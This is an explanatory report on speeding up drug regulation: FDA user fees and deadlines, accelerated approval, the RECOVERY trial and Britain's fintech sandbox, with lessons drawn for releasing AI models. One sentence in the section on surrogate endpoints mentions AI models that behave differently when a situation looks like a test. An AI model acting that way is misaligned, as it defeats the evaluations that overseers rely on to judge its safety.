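An American company can't sell a new drug until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves it, whereas the US military can field a weapon that did badly in its operational tests. In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge drug companies fees and use the money to hire more reviewers, and the FDA accepted review deadlines in return. This is probably the closest historical example of a government adding capacity to a review that products must pass before release. Drugs reached patients sooner, and researchers still disagree about whether the drugs approved also became more dangerous.

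### From the laboratory to approval

A company tests a possible drug in the laboratory and on animals, then on people in three phases. In Phase I, the company usually gives the drug to a few dozen healthy volunteers to look for safe doses. In Phase II, it gives the drug to perhaps a few hundred patients to see whether the drug seems to work. In Phase III, it compares the drug with a placebo or an existing treatment in a much larger group, often several thousand people. Human trials typically last five to ten years, and about 90% of the drugs that enter them never win approval, according to Cohen, Gurun and Li (2020), in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*.

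The company then sends the FDA an application, which can run to 100,000 pages. *U.S. Food and Drug Administration*, a review written for emergency doctors, explains that the FDA doesn't test drugs itself. FDA reviewers check the company's evidence and decide whether the drug's benefits justify its risks. They also decide the dose, the permitted uses and the warnings. A rushed reviewer could approve a drug that should have been rejected, or approve a good drug at an unsafe dose.

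Even a careful reviewer can't find a side effect that the trials were too small to reveal. If a side effect affects one patient in 1,000, there is a 95% chance that at least one of 3,000 trial patients will have it. If it affects one in 10,000, the chance is only 26%, and doctors may not realise that the drug caused a single case. Spending six more months on the same documents doesn't change these odds, but in that time the FDA can ask for another trial or learn from countries where the drug is already on sale.

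### The 1962 law and the "drug lag"

Before 1962, a company had to show only that its drug was safe, and could normally start selling it 60 days after applying unless the FDA objected. Then thalidomide, a sedative sold mostly outside the United States, caused severe birth defects in thousands of children. Congress responded with the Kefauver-Harris Amendments, which required companies to prove that their drugs worked and to wait for the FDA's approval, however long that took.

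The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1973 that this had been a mistake. The number of new drugs had fallen by more than half, and he found no measurable improvement to make up for it. He calculated that consumers were worse off overall. A year later, the pharmacologist William Wardell described a "drug lag", in which Americans waited years for drugs that British patients could already get. *Ethics as if Your Life Depended on It*, a recent attack on slow approvals, relies on both men's work.

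Peltzman's critics thought he blamed the law for too much of the decline in new drugs. The number of new drugs had started to fall before 1962, and it fell in other countries too. In 1978 Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Glenn Thomas compared the United States with Britain and found that the productivity of drug research had fallen in both countries, but more in the United States, which suggests that the law caused part of the decline. Peltzman also inferred the value of drugs from their sales, which is a problem because the law was aimed at drugs that sold well even though they didn't work.

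Regulators have a reason to be too slow. The FDA takes the blame if it approves a dangerous drug, because the victims can be identified, but if it delays a good one, hardly anyone knows which patients would have lived. The right amount of caution also depends on the disease. Drug trials conventionally accept a 2.5% chance that a useless drug will look effective. *Ethics as if Your Life Depended on It* cites an analysis that puts the best threshold at 24–28% for pancreatic cancer, which kills most patients quickly.

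By the late 1980s a typical drug took more than 12 years from first synthesis to approval, including 2.6 years of FDA review. AIDS activists demanded faster access, and the FDA created quicker routes for life-threatening diseases. One route, created in 1992, lets the FDA approve a drug based on its effect on a surrogate endpoint, such as tumour growth.

### More reviewers and a deadline

The Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992 also covered ordinary drugs. Congress was worried about the backlog of applications and its effect on patients, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Prescription Drug User Fee Act*. Companies began to pay a fee with each application, and the fee had reached $573,500 by 2004. The FDA agreed to a goal of reviewing 90% of applications within six months for priority drugs, which promise a significant advance on existing treatments, and within 12 months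 (later 10) for the rest. The FDA can meet these deadlines by either approving or refusing a drug.

Reviews became much shorter. Grabowski and Wang's *Do Faster FDA Drug Reviews Adversely Affect Patient Safety?* cites figures from the economist Ernst Berndt and his colleagues. Other figures come from KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress* and from *Faster new drug review is linked to more adverse drug reactions*, a summary of the economist Mary Olson's work by AHRQ, a federal research agency.

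| Figures from | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Berndt and colleagues, in Grabowski and Wang | 24.2 months (1992) | 14.2 months (2002) |
| KFF Health News | 33 months (1991) | 19 months (2001) |
| Olson, in AHRQ | 31 months (1990–92) | under 17 months (1996–2001) |

The levels differ, presumably because the researchers counted different drugs in different ways, but the fall is 10 to 14 months in each case. That is 7–10% of a 12-year development time. It is still worth a lot to a company, which gets that many more months of sales before its patent expires.

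Review times had started to fall before the 1992 act, and Berndt and colleagues attributed about two-thirds of the later decline to it. A change in the mix of drugs may also have shortened review times, since priority drugs have the shortest deadlines. *Analysis of US Food and Drug Administration new drug and biologic approvals* found that the average number of priority approvals more than doubled after the act.

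The effect of the reviewers is harder to separate from that of the deadlines, since both arrived together. The best evidence comes from Carpenter, Chernew and Smith (2003), who studied 843 applications submitted between 1977 and 2000. Most of those years came before the act, so the FDA's staff had grown and shrunk without its deadlines. Reviews were 3.3 months shorter for every 100 extra staff, and the amount of money for staff mattered much more than whether it came from taxpayers or companies. At that rate, about 200 extra staff would explain two-thirds of a ten-month fall, or 6.7 months. The fees paid for several hundred, so extra staff could account for the whole effect, even if each new reviewer helped less than the one before.

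The deadlines probably had more influence on how the FDA used its new staff. A National Academies committee concluded that the FDA had used the growth largely to shorten reviews rather than to add the wider range of skills it needed. Congress's auditors, the GAO, found in *Food and Drug Administration* (2002) that the act had contributed to heavier workloads, more resignations and less training for reviewers. The FDA had much more money, but it had promised to use that money to work faster. If Congress had paid for the reviewers without asking for deadlines, the FDA might have spent more of their time on training and on monitoring drugs already on sale.

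### Drugs approved just before the deadline

In March 2008, Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn published a study in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that suggested the deadlines were dangerous. They compared drugs the FDA approved in the last two months before a deadline with drugs it approved at other times. If reviewers were rushing, the first group should have had more safety problems later.

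Faster review did reduce safety. Companies were more likely to withdraw drugs approved just before a deadline for safety reasons, revise how they made them or change their labels than they were with other drugs, according to the Harvard News Office (2008). The odds of withdrawal were 5.5 times as high. If 2% of other drugs were withdrawn, that would mean about 10% of those approved just before a deadline. But withdrawals are so rare that the plausible range ran from 1.3 to 27.8 times, and moving a few drugs from one group to the other could change the result substantially.

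Errors in the data therefore mattered. Clark Nardinelli, Michael Lanthier and Robert Temple of the FDA replied in the same journal that the researchers had got some of the data wrong and that the finding was not robust. Carpenter and his co-authors corrected their data but stood by their main conclusion. A 2012 study by Carpenter and other colleagues again linked deadlines to safety problems. Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli reported more errors and missing variables in a comment on that study, *Time Enough for Safety*. When they corrected for both, the link was no longer statistically significant.

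The FDA's staff had an interest in defending its record, but Carpenter had to correct his data, so his results are weak evidence by themselves. Cohen and colleagues found better evidence of rushing by looking at deadlines that no law had set. Regulators in the United States, the European Union, Japan, China and South Korea issued 18.6% of their approvals in December, more than twice what an even spread across the months would give. Approvals also rose at the end of each month and before Thanksgiving in the United States and Lunar New Year in Asia.

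Drugs approved in these busy periods had more reported side effects, including more deaths. These drugs did not seem more complicated than others, and companies did not seem to time their applications to get a December decision. The side effects were worse in years when regulators had approved few drugs before December and had more catching up to do. Cohen and colleagues roughly estimated that rushed reviews caused 1,400 to 9,000 deaths a year. They could not measure how many patients benefited from getting the drugs sooner, so they did not conclude that the rush did more harm than good.

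These results suggest that part of the danger comes from approvals bunching up at certain times of the year, and would remain even if reviewers had plenty of time on average. Cohen and colleagues propose spreading approvals more evenly, or giving some of the drugs approved in busy periods a second look before they go on sale.

### Counting adverse reactions

Olson (2008), in *The risk we bear*, used review speed itself instead of deadlines. For 310 drugs approved between 1990 and 2001, she counted the serious reactions that doctors and patients reported to the FDA in each drug's first two years. She adjusted for factors such as how novel the drug was, how many people used it and how ill they were. A review ten months shorter was associated with 12% more reports of serious reactions and 11% more reports of deaths.

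For the average drug, this is a small number of deaths. The 310 drugs had 17,797 reported deaths among them, or about 57 each, so 11% is about six more per drug over two years. A good heart drug could easily prevent more than six deaths by reaching patients ten months sooner. But reporting is voluntary, and reviews of such systems have found that 94% of reactions to some kinds of drugs go unreported. If that were true of these deaths, the increase would be about 105 per drug. (Some of the reported deaths will also have had nothing to do with the drug.)

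Grabowski and Wang used the same FDA reports in a similar analysis of drugs introduced between 1992 and 2002, and found no link between review time and serious reactions. So the effect seems to depend on which drugs and adjustments a researcher chooses, and it is probably small if it exists.

However, both analyses found that drugs had more adverse reactions if they reached the United States soon after their first launch abroad. When Americans got drugs later than Europeans, the FDA could learn from European patients. As its reviews got faster, it lost some of this information. Both analyses treat the gap between launches as a separate factor, even though faster review shortens it, so they may miss some of the danger of approving drugs early.

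The source of the money seems to have mattered less. Some critics feared that relying on company fees would make the FDA lenient with the companies. By the 2006 financial year, fees made up 42.5% of the FDA drug centre's budget, according to the National Academies. But after adjusting for review speed, Olson found little connection between the fees and adverse reactions.

### Life-years gained and lost

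Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2008), in *Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA*, tried to compare the benefits and harm of the user-fee law in years of life. From drug sales and review times, they estimated that the law had produced $14–31 billion in benefits by getting drugs to market sooner, which they converted into 140,000 to 310,000 years. To estimate the harm, they assumed that the law had caused every later safety withdrawal and that the withdrawn drugs had helped nobody. Even with these assumptions, the loss was at most about 56,000 years.

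The estimated gain in years of life is less certain than it looks, because nobody counted people who lived longer. Philipson and colleagues effectively divided the dollar value of faster review's benefits by $100,000 per year of life, and those benefits included $7–11 billion for drug companies. Patients' own benefit was $7–20 billion, or 70,000 to 200,000 years at the same rate. The low end is not much more than the 56,000 years lost.

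The estimated loss may be far too low because of a single drug, Vioxx. Merck began selling it for arthritis in 1999 and withdrew it in 2004 after finding that it raised the risk of heart attacks. Philipson and colleagues counted 1,349 deaths, using reports to the FDA. David Graham, an FDA scientist, and his colleagues used the records of a Californian health plan to estimate in 2005 that Vioxx had caused 88,000 to 140,000 serious cases of heart disease in the United States, of which 44% were fatal. The lower figure implies about 38,700 deaths. If each death meant the loss of 16.2 years of life, as Philipson and colleagues assumed, the total loss was about 627,000 years, or twice their highest estimate of the law's benefits.

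Another FDA official dismissed Graham's figures because they came from a model with many assumptions. It is also unclear whether a slower review would have kept Vioxx off the market. The FDA approved the drug after a six-month review. Ten months later, in March 2000, the first large trial to show the heart problem ended. A two-year review, the average in 1992, would still have been under way. But the FDA left Vioxx on sale after seeing those results and did not change the label until 2002, so it might have approved the drug anyway.

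Faster review probably reduced drug safety somewhat. For a typical drug the added harm looks small, and patients probably gained more from getting the drug early. But one bad decision about a very popular drug can cancel out the gains from hundreds of good ones, so the average effect is weak evidence of whether the whole policy saved lives. For the same reason, the FDA should probably be slowest with drugs that millions of people will take for conditions that aren't life-threatening, at least when other treatments exist.

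### Reviews in one or two months

In June 2025 the FDA announced a much bigger speedup. Under its national priority voucher scheme, it would aim to review chosen drugs in one to two months instead of 10 to 12. A drug had to serve at least one of five national priorities, such as affordability or moving production to the United States. By 12 November 2026 the FDA had awarded 22 vouchers and approved 12 of the drugs, several of them at least eight months sooner than usual, according to *FDA Reportedly Shelves Commissioner's National Priority Voucher Program* (McGovern, 2026).

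The FDA may have saved some of this time without reviewing drugs less carefully. Companies could submit parts of an application as they finished them, so reviewers could start before the official review period began. Companies also got more contact with FDA staff, which can resolve a question in a day that might otherwise take weeks. The FDA kept its usual standards for approval, at least officially.

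But the 1992 law paid for many more reviewers, and the vouchers brought no comparable increase. A few months before the voucher scheme began, the government announced plans to cut about 3,500 jobs at the FDA, though it said it would spare drug reviewers. If the number of reviewers stays the same, moving one drug to the front of the queue can make others wait longer. Peter Stein, who used to run the FDA's Office of New Drugs, called the timetable almost "an insult to the FDA reviewers", according to *DIA*, a conference report from RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals.

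Critics also suspected that the FDA was favouring companies that had met President Trump's demands, for example by lowering their prices. Barrie (2026) reported in *FDA puts commissioner’s priority voucher framework on ice* that experts consistently questioned how the agency chose the winners. Even industry groups asked for more openness (RAPS's *Industry groups press FDA for transparency, next steps for CNPV program*). A government that can choose whose product goes first can also use speed as a favour, and this would be just as tempting with AI models.

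The scheme may already be over. The FDA has awarded no vouchers since its commissioner, Marty Makary, left in May 2026. Reuters reported in November that the agency had shelved the scheme, but the health department says it is still running. The FDA's career scientists have taken back control of the timetables for the remaining drugs. They approved the newest voucher drug for pancreatic cancer without the scheme's special council, in about the time a breakthrough cancer treatment normally takes, so it is doubtful that the voucher saved any time.

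Nobody knows yet whether the fast reviews did any harm. Olson counted reactions over two years, but the scheme is only 18 months old. Twelve drugs are also far too few to reveal a 12% increase like the one she found among 310. The risk probably varies a lot among the twelve. One is a higher dose of Wegovy, an obesity drug that doctors already know well. Another, Foundayo, is a new obesity pill that could become very popular. If five million people took it, a side effect that affected one in 10,000 would harm 500 of them, and a trial of 3,000 patients would probably have missed it.

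### How drugs differ from AI models

More reviewers made drugs available sooner because companies had to wait for their review. AI developers mostly decide for themselves when to stop testing, so extra government testers would affect their release dates less. Drug companies race each other too, and the first drug of its kind often earns the most. But a drug company that is behind can't skip phase III trials to catch up, while an AI company can usually cut its tests short.

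Drugs also stay the same after approval. The Vioxx that patients took in 2004 was the same chemical that the FDA had approved in 1999, so all five years of evidence applied to one product. AI companies update or replace their models every few months, and customers connect them to tools that nobody tested them with. By the time a researcher had collected two years of accident reports, as Olson did for drugs, the model would probably be out of use. An AI regulator would therefore get less help from monitoring after release, and would need to approve the developer's process for changing the model as well as the model itself.

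The most important difference between drugs and AI models is who gets hurt. With some exceptions, such as antibiotics that breed resistant bacteria, a drug mainly harms the people who take it, and they hope to benefit from it. A dying patient can reasonably accept a high risk. The victims of a cyberattack carried out with an AI model may never have used the model or agreed to any risk, so it is much less fair to weigh their losses against its users' gains. Drug injuries also tend to build up one patient at a time, which gives a company the chance to stop selling the drug, as Merck eventually did. A single misuse of a very capable model could do enormous damage before anyone could withdraw it.

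## What happens when drugs are approved early and tested afterwards?

User fees helped the FDA review a company's evidence faster. Accelerated approval, which the FDA created in 1992 during the AIDS epidemic, lets a company sell a drug before it has finished collecting the evidence, on condition that it proves the benefit afterwards.

### How accelerated approval works

A drug trial normally measures how patients feel, how well they function or how long they live. A surrogate endpoint is a measurement used in place of these outcomes. Some surrogates have a long record of predicting them. For example, drugs that lower LDL cholesterol also reduce heart attacks, so the FDA gives ordinary approval to new drugs that lower it. For accelerated approval, the surrogate only has to be "reasonably likely" to predict a benefit. The disease must also be serious, and the FDA considers whether patients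 have other treatments.

*Strengthening the FDA's Accelerated Approval Pathway* (Kaltenboeck, Ollendorf and Emond, 2026) explains that a surrogate has to predict how the outcome will change after treatment, not just correlate with it. Patients with small tumours usually live longer than patients with large ones. But a drug can shrink tumours without extending lives, perhaps because the tumours soon grow back or the drug is toxic.

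After accelerated approval, doctors can prescribe the drug while the company runs a confirmatory trial. If the trial shows a benefit, the FDA grants full approval. If the trial fails, or the company doesn't carry it out properly, the FDA can withdraw the approval. *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* (Tibau, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) estimates that accelerated approval saved about three years on important drugs, far more than the 10 to 14 months the FDA cut from its reviews.

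### How many of the drugs worked

*Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval* (Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff, 2024) followed all 46 accelerated approvals for cancer granted from 2013 to 2017 for more than five years. (A drug approved for two cancers counts twice.) Confirmatory trials showed that 20 (43%) helped patients live longer or better. Another 19 showed no such benefit, and seven still had no result after a median of 6.3 years.

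The FDA nevertheless converted 29 of the 46 to full approval, so at least nine got it without proof that they helped patients live longer or better. Another ten lost their approval. Liu and colleagues found that the FDA relied on survival in only 19 of the 48 conversions of approvals granted between 2013 and 2023. In most of the others it relied on a second surrogate, such as the time before the cancer grew. Cliff argued in *Fewer Than Half of Accelerated Approval Drugs Showed Clinical Benefit* (2024), a release from the American Association for Cancer Research, that the FDA loses much of its leverage after converting an approval, because it becomes harder to withdraw the drug or make the company finish further trials.

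The 43% may be too low. Patients in the comparison group often switch to the new drug when their cancer grows, which hides some of its effect on survival, and some trials are too small to detect a modest gain. But a statistically significant gain can still be too small to matter to patients.

*Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs* (Naci, Shahzad and colleagues, 2025) estimated how much life the early approvals added. It covered about 179,000 patients on Medicare, the public insurance scheme for older Americans, who received drugs under 90 accelerated approvals. Only 45% got a drug with a proven survival benefit, and 17% got one that later lost its approval. The drugs added about 76,000 years of life in total, an average of five months per patient, and three of the 90 approvals produced 68% of that gain.

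Early approval therefore did a lot of good, mostly through a few very effective drugs, but it was expensive. Medicare spent an extra $263,000 for each year of life gained. In their study of user fees, Philipson and his colleagues valued a year of life at $100,000, less than half that amount.

A surrogate endpoint also measures only the hoped-for benefit, so it does not detect harm. The FDA approved Andexxa, which reverses the effect of blood thinners, in May 2018. A later trial found dangerous clots in 14.6% of patients who received it, compared with 6.9% of those given usual care. The approval lasted more than seven years, until December 2025, according to IntuitionLabs' *Accelerated Approval Confirmatory Trial Status 2026* (2026).

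### Aducanumab and the amyloid dispute

People with Alzheimer's disease have plaques of a protein called amyloid in their brains. Biogen's drug aducanumab, sold as Aduhelm, removes some of this plaque, but it was much less clear whether removing it helped patients. Biogen had run two large trials that measured patients' mental decline directly. In one, patients on a high dose declined slightly more slowly than patients on a placebo, but in the other they didn't. The FDA's outside advisers voted against approving the drug.

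In June 2021 the FDA gave it accelerated approval instead, using the reduction in plaque as a surrogate. Three of the advisers resigned. The main objection, as Kaltenboeck and colleagues describe it, was that companies had already collected direct evidence of the drug's effect on patients, and the FDA had judged it too weak for full approval. A surrogate is easier to justify when that evidence doesn't exist yet. The FDA's defenders could point out that the two trials disagreed, that Biogen had stopped both early, and that patients had no other drug that might slow the disease. These are good reasons to run another trial quickly, but the FDA gave Biogen about nine years to complete one.

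Biogen first priced the drug at $56,000 a year, and Medicare covered it only for patients in approved studies. In 2024 Biogen dropped the drug and ended the confirmatory trial early, with about 1,000 patients enrolled, according to Pink Sheet's *US FDA Has History Of Pushing Sponsors On Confirmatory Trials … Sometimes*. The approval ended that November, after more than three years in which no one had settled whether the drug worked.

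The same surrogate caused less trouble with a second amyloid drug, lecanemab. The surrogate was no better established than before, but patients had to rely on it for only six months. When the FDA gave lecanemab accelerated approval in January 2023, a trial of about 1,800 patients had already finished measuring their decline. The trial showed a modest benefit, and the FDA granted full approval that July.

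Joseph Ross and his colleagues examined 37 surrogates that the FDA had listed for diseases other than cancer and found that most lacked strong evidence from published reviews of trials, according to Precision Medicine Online's *With New Authorities, FDA Continuing to Balance Access, Uncertainty*.

### Why confirmatory trials run late

By the end of 2021 the FDA had granted 278 accelerated approvals. *Delays in Confirmatory Trials for Drug Applications Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval*, a 2022 report by the health department's inspector general, found that 104 of them still had unfinished trials. Thirty-five of those approvals had a trial past its original completion date, and for four of them the trial was five to nearly 12 years late. Public insurance had spent more than $18 billion in four years on the drugs with late trials.

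Another analysis covered 100 trials that companies had completed, or should have completed, by September 2021. HCPLive reported that 54 were late. Among non-cancer trials, 93% were late, according to RAPS.

Once a company can sell its drug, a confirmatory trial costs money and may end the sales. The inspector general wrote that companies "may have little incentive" to finish the trial promptly. Patients also have a reason not to join, since they may get a placebo in the trial when they could get the drug from a doctor. Recruiting is even harder for rare diseases because there are so few patients.

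Suppose a trial needs 600 patients and recruits 30 a month before approval but only 10 a month afterwards. If the company starts recruiting on the day of approval, it needs 60 months. If it starts a year earlier, it already has 360 patients on that day and needs only 24 months more. Starting one year earlier saves three years of uncertainty. (The numbers are illustrative.)

Tibau and colleagues found a gap of about this size among 102 cancer approvals that the FDA later converted to full approval. The table gives the median number of years to conversion.

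| Feature of the drug or trial | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmatory trial under way at accelerated approval | 2.8 | 5.6 |
| Most serious type of safety warning at accelerated approval | 4.6 | 2.9 |
| Confirmatory trial showed longer survival | 2.2 | 3.7 |

Some of the gap in the first row may have other causes. A company with a promising drug has more reason to start its trial early, and a trial of a very effective drug can show a benefit sooner, because a large difference in survival is detectable after fewer deaths. But the recruitment problem is real, and Tibau and colleagues reasonably advise patients and doctors to treat a delayed trial as a warning sign.

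### The 2022 reform

After the aducanumab dispute, Congress changed the law in December 2022. The FDA can now require a company to have its confirmatory trial under way before approval. It also has a faster procedure for withdrawing a drug, and companies must report on their trials about every 180 days instead of once a year.

The law doesn't define "under way". The FDA's draft guidance, *Accelerated Approval and Considerations for Determining Whether a Confirmatory Trial is Underway* (2025), sets three conditions. The trial must have a realistic completion date, the company's progress and plans must make timely completion likely, and the company must have started enrolling patients. If recruiting patients after approval looks especially difficult, the FDA may ask the company to enrol everyone before approval. It may also make exceptions, such as for some very rare diseases.

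This rule can delay a drug. Suppose a company needs six extra months to start its trial, the result then comes three years after approval instead of six, and 10,000 patients a year take the drug. If the drug works, 5,000 patients go without it during the delay. If it doesn't, 30,000 fewer patients take it before the result comes in. The rule is therefore worthwhile unless the drug is very likely to work or the disease kills quickly.

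Companies seem to be starting confirmatory trials earlier. Pink Sheet's *FDORA Effect?* (2024) reports that 10 of the 11 new drugs and vaccines given accelerated approval in 2023 had a confirmatory trial under way or completed. The exception was a vaccine for a tropical disease. The sample is small, however, and 79% of the older cancer approvals in the table above also had a trial under way or completed.

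Withdrawals have become faster too. The FDA needed 11 months to withdraw the cancer drug Avastin for breast cancer against its maker's objections, and 30 months for Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature birth. It used its new powers to withdraw Pepaxto, a blood cancer drug, in seven months. According to Kaltenboeck and colleagues, six cancer approvals were withdrawn between 1999 and 2021, and 25 have been withdrawn since. But the rise began before the reform, when the FDA started to review old approvals more actively, so the reform can't be the only cause.

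It is too early to tell whether the new trials will finish on time, because confirmation typically takes about three years. The FDA is still resolving older cases. Attobrah (2026) reported in *FDA Withdraws Zepzelca Approval for Previously Treated Small Cell Lung Cancer* that the FDA had withdrawn its approval for one use of Zepzelca on 30 September, after the confirmatory trial failed to show longer survival. The FDA had approved that use six years earlier, in June 2020, for a cancer that often kills within months of returning.

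The FDA has also been flexible. In September 2025 it approved Forzinity for Barth syndrome, a genetic disease with fewer than 150 known living patients in the United States, and gave the company until early 2026 to start enrolling patients in its confirmatory trial. The company had planned to pay for the trial by selling a voucher it would receive on approval. Requiring enrollment to start before approval might have left these patients with neither a drug nor a trial.

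The reform applies only to accelerated approval, so a bigger gap would open if the FDA gave full approval to drugs with only surrogate evidence. RAPS's *Researchers concerned by underutilization of accelerated approval in oncology* reports that researchers who studied 385 cancer approvals from 2006 to 2025 worried that the FDA was using accelerated approval too little. They also found a rise in approvals based on tumour response and on trials with no comparison group.

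### RECOVERY and the 89-day answer

Britain's RECOVERY trial, which tested treatments for people in hospital with COVID-19, produced strong evidence in about three months. It began recruiting on 19 March 2020, nine days after the researchers submitted their plan. By 8 June, 176 hospitals had enrolled 11,303 patients, according to *Improving patient recruitment to randomised trials can be cost-effective*.

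The trial randomly assigned patients to usual care alone or to usual care plus one of four drugs: dexamethasone, a cheap steroid; hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug; lopinavir-ritonavir, an HIV treatment; or azithromycin, an antibiotic. The researchers counted how many patients died within 28 days. They could drop a drug as soon as it was clear whether it worked, and add another without setting up a new trial.

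On 16 June, 89 days after recruitment began, the researchers announced that dexamethasone saved lives. They had compared 2,104 patients assigned the drug with 4,321 who were not. Deaths fell by about 36% among patients on ventilators and 18% among those receiving only oxygen. *Dexamethasone for Inpatients With COVID-19 in a National Cohort* repeats these figures. Patients who needed neither ventilators nor oxygen did not benefit. A small trial would probably have missed this difference, and doctors might have given the steroid to patients it did not help.

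RECOVERY was just as useful for ruling drugs out. *Effects of rapid recruitment and dissemination on Covid-19 mortality* describes how, eleven days before the dexamethasone result, the researchers announced that hydroxychloroquine did not work, and how lopinavir-ritonavir failed soon afterwards. The trial later found no survival benefit from azithromycin, aspirin, the gout drug colchicine or plasma from recovered patients.

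Sharing the comparison group saved a lot of effort. A shared trial with 2,000 patients on each of four drugs and 4,000 on usual care needs 12,000 people. Four separate trials with groups of the same size would need 24,000, as well as four sets of approvals, staff and agreements with hospitals, and they would compete with each other for patients.

RECOVERY had no placebo, and doctors and patients knew who was getting which drug. These weaknesses matter less when the outcome is death than when patients report whether they feel better. The trial also had unusually good conditions, with a national health service, many patients, and an outcome that took only 28 days to measure. A shared network might help an Alzheimer's trial recruit faster, but researchers would still have to wait many months to see whether patients declined.

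### Faster evidence and less evidence

Hydroxychloroquine shows the difference between collecting evidence faster and requiring less of it. On 28 March 2020, the FDA authorised emergency use of the drug for COVID-19 on very thin evidence, which got it to patients sooner. The RECOVERY trial took longer, but it correctly found that the drug did not help, and doctors could stop using it. The FDA revoked the authorisation on 15 June, ten days after the trial's result.

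Requiring less evidence can still be the better choice. The early HIV drugs saved people who could not have waited for full trials, and the three best approvals in Naci and colleagues' study added more than 50,000 years of life. But a regulator that accepts less evidence before sale needs a reliable way to get the rest and act on it. The 2022 reform helps by speeding up the later evidence, though the standard for early approval stays low.

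Most AI safety tests are surrogates too. A developer wants to know how often its model will contribute to serious harm, but it measures how often the model refuses dangerous requests or leaves a sandbox. Such a test is a good surrogate only if changes that improve the score also reduce the harm. Nobody has established this for catastrophic harms, which are too rare to count. The link between score and harm is even weaker for models that behave differently when a situation looks like a test. If a new tool runs the same tests in one week instead of six, the developer has the same evidence sooner. But if the developer also drops a slow study with human experts because the automated scores look good, it has lowered its standard of evidence. AI developers also have nothing quite like a confirmatory trial to check after release whether the scores predicted real harm. A rule modelled on the 2022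 reform could require that, before release, a developer has a working system for detecting and counting misuse.

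## Do regulatory sandboxes reduce risk or speed market entry?

A regulatory sandbox is more cautious than accelerated approval because it limits how many customers can try a product and for how long. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) created the first sandbox, and more than 95 other regulators have copied it, according to the FCA's *10 Year Anniversary*. Firms that enter the British sandbox raise more money and survive longer than similar firms, though researchers disagree about whether the sandbox is the reason. Nobody seems to have measured whether the sandbox makes customers safer.

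### From application to exit

A firm has to show that its product is meant for the British market, is genuinely new, would benefit consumers and is ready to test. It also has to explain why it needs the sandbox. Both big banks and start-ups can apply, but the FCA excludes tests that involve taking deposits or underwriting insurance, because the rules for those are too complex.

Getting into the FCA's sandbox has become harder. The FCA accepted 24 of the 69 firms that applied in the first round. In the year to March 2026, it received 142 applications and accepted 14, according to its *Information on number of sandbox applications received from 2021-2025* (2026), although some may still have been pending.

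The FCA's *Apply to the Regulatory Sandbox* gives the usual length of each stage:

| Stage | Usual time |
|---|---|
| First check of the application | 2–3 weeks |
| Full assessment by a panel | 8–12 weeks |
| Preparing the test | about 4 weeks |
| Testing with customers | about 6 months |
| Final report | within 3 months of the test |

A firm therefore needs 40 to 45 weeks from application to the end of the test, plus any wait for a licence.

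The FCA's sandbox relaxes fewer rules than its name suggests. Most start-ups get a restricted authorisation, a licence that covers only the agreed test and may limit the number or type of customers. The requirements are lighter because the test is small. The FCA can also waive or modify one of its own rules if the rule is too burdensome for the test, but it can't waive national or international law. Where neither guidance nor a waiver is possible, it can promise in writing not to discipline the firm over the test. The FCA's *Regulatory Sandbox* says this promise doesn't limit what the firm owes its customers.

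At the end of the test, the firm reports its results and can apply to have the restrictions lifted. Around 90% of the firms that finished testing in the first round moved towards a wider launch, according to the FCA's *Regulatory sandbox lessons learned report* (2017). About a third of the firms that tested significantly changed their business model before a wider launch. So the FCA rejects far more firms when they apply than testing stops later, and the test mostly helps firms improve products they go on to sell.

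### How the scheme protects customers

Every firm needs a plan for ending its test at any point with minimal harm to customers. One firm in the first two rounds used its plan because too few people wanted the product.

The FCA adds other safeguards to suit the product. It required many of the firms that sent money abroad using digital currencies to guarantee full refunds for lost money. A firm that promised to sell customers' homes within 90 days or lend them 95% of the value had to hold extra capital in case it couldn't sell. Most firms offering automated financial advice had to have a qualified adviser check it. In one of these tests, customers got their advice immediately but were told not to act on it until a second message confirmed it was suitable.

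These measures probably prevent much harm during the test, but some of them end when the test does. If an adviser corrects one automated recommendation in 50, customers in the test are safe, and the firm can fix the fault. If the firm then launches without the adviser, any faults that nobody noticed will reach many more people. A six-month test is also too short to reveal some kinds of bad advice, because a customer who withdraws too much from a pension at 60 may not notice the problem until 75.

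### Do admitted firms raise more money?

*Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding* (Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues, 2020) followed 56 firms from the first five rounds of the FCA's sandbox, using data from 2014 to mid-2019. The FCA admitted firms in batches, so the researchers could compare firms that had already entered with firms that would enter later. This is a good design because the FCA chose both groups.

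Firms raised about 15% more capital in the two years after entering the sandbox, or $700,000 on an average deal. Their chance of raising any money in a given quarter rose by 3.1 percentage points, about half the average of 6.1%. The researchers also matched 54 of the firms to 158 financial technology firms that never entered the sandbox but were similar in age, industry, location and a few other ways. The increase was again about 15%.

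The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. Firms raised nothing in about 94% of the quarters, and because zero has no logarithm, Cornelli and colleagues added one to every amount before taking logs. A percentage calculated this way depends partly on the unit in which the money is measured, but they report that other ways of handling the zeros gave similar results.

The gains were also larger for young and small firms, and for money from investors who were foreign or new to the firm. They were smaller if the chief executive had a background in financial law. This suggests that the FCA's supervision reassures investors who know little about a firm, and that its advice helps managers who don't know the rules.

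Hellmann, Montag and Vulkan (2022), in *The Impact of the Regulatory Sandbox on the FinTech Industry*, studied the same five rounds and found less favourable results. Sandbox firms did better than matched firms outside the sandbox, but they did no better after entering than before. On this evidence, the FCA was picking good firms rather than improving them. However, the study could easily have missed a modest benefit because it had only 38 sandbox firms in the funding data and 46 in the company accounts, each matched to a single outside firm.

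Hellmann and colleagues found that after one start-up entered the sandbox, more start-ups appeared in the same industry and they raised more money. The researchers suggest that firms outside the sandbox can copy an arrangement once the FCA has accepted it from another firm. Another possible explanation is that firms apply when their industry is already about to grow. If the sandbox did cause the increase, it brings more competitors to market than the few firms it admits.

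### Survival and selection bias

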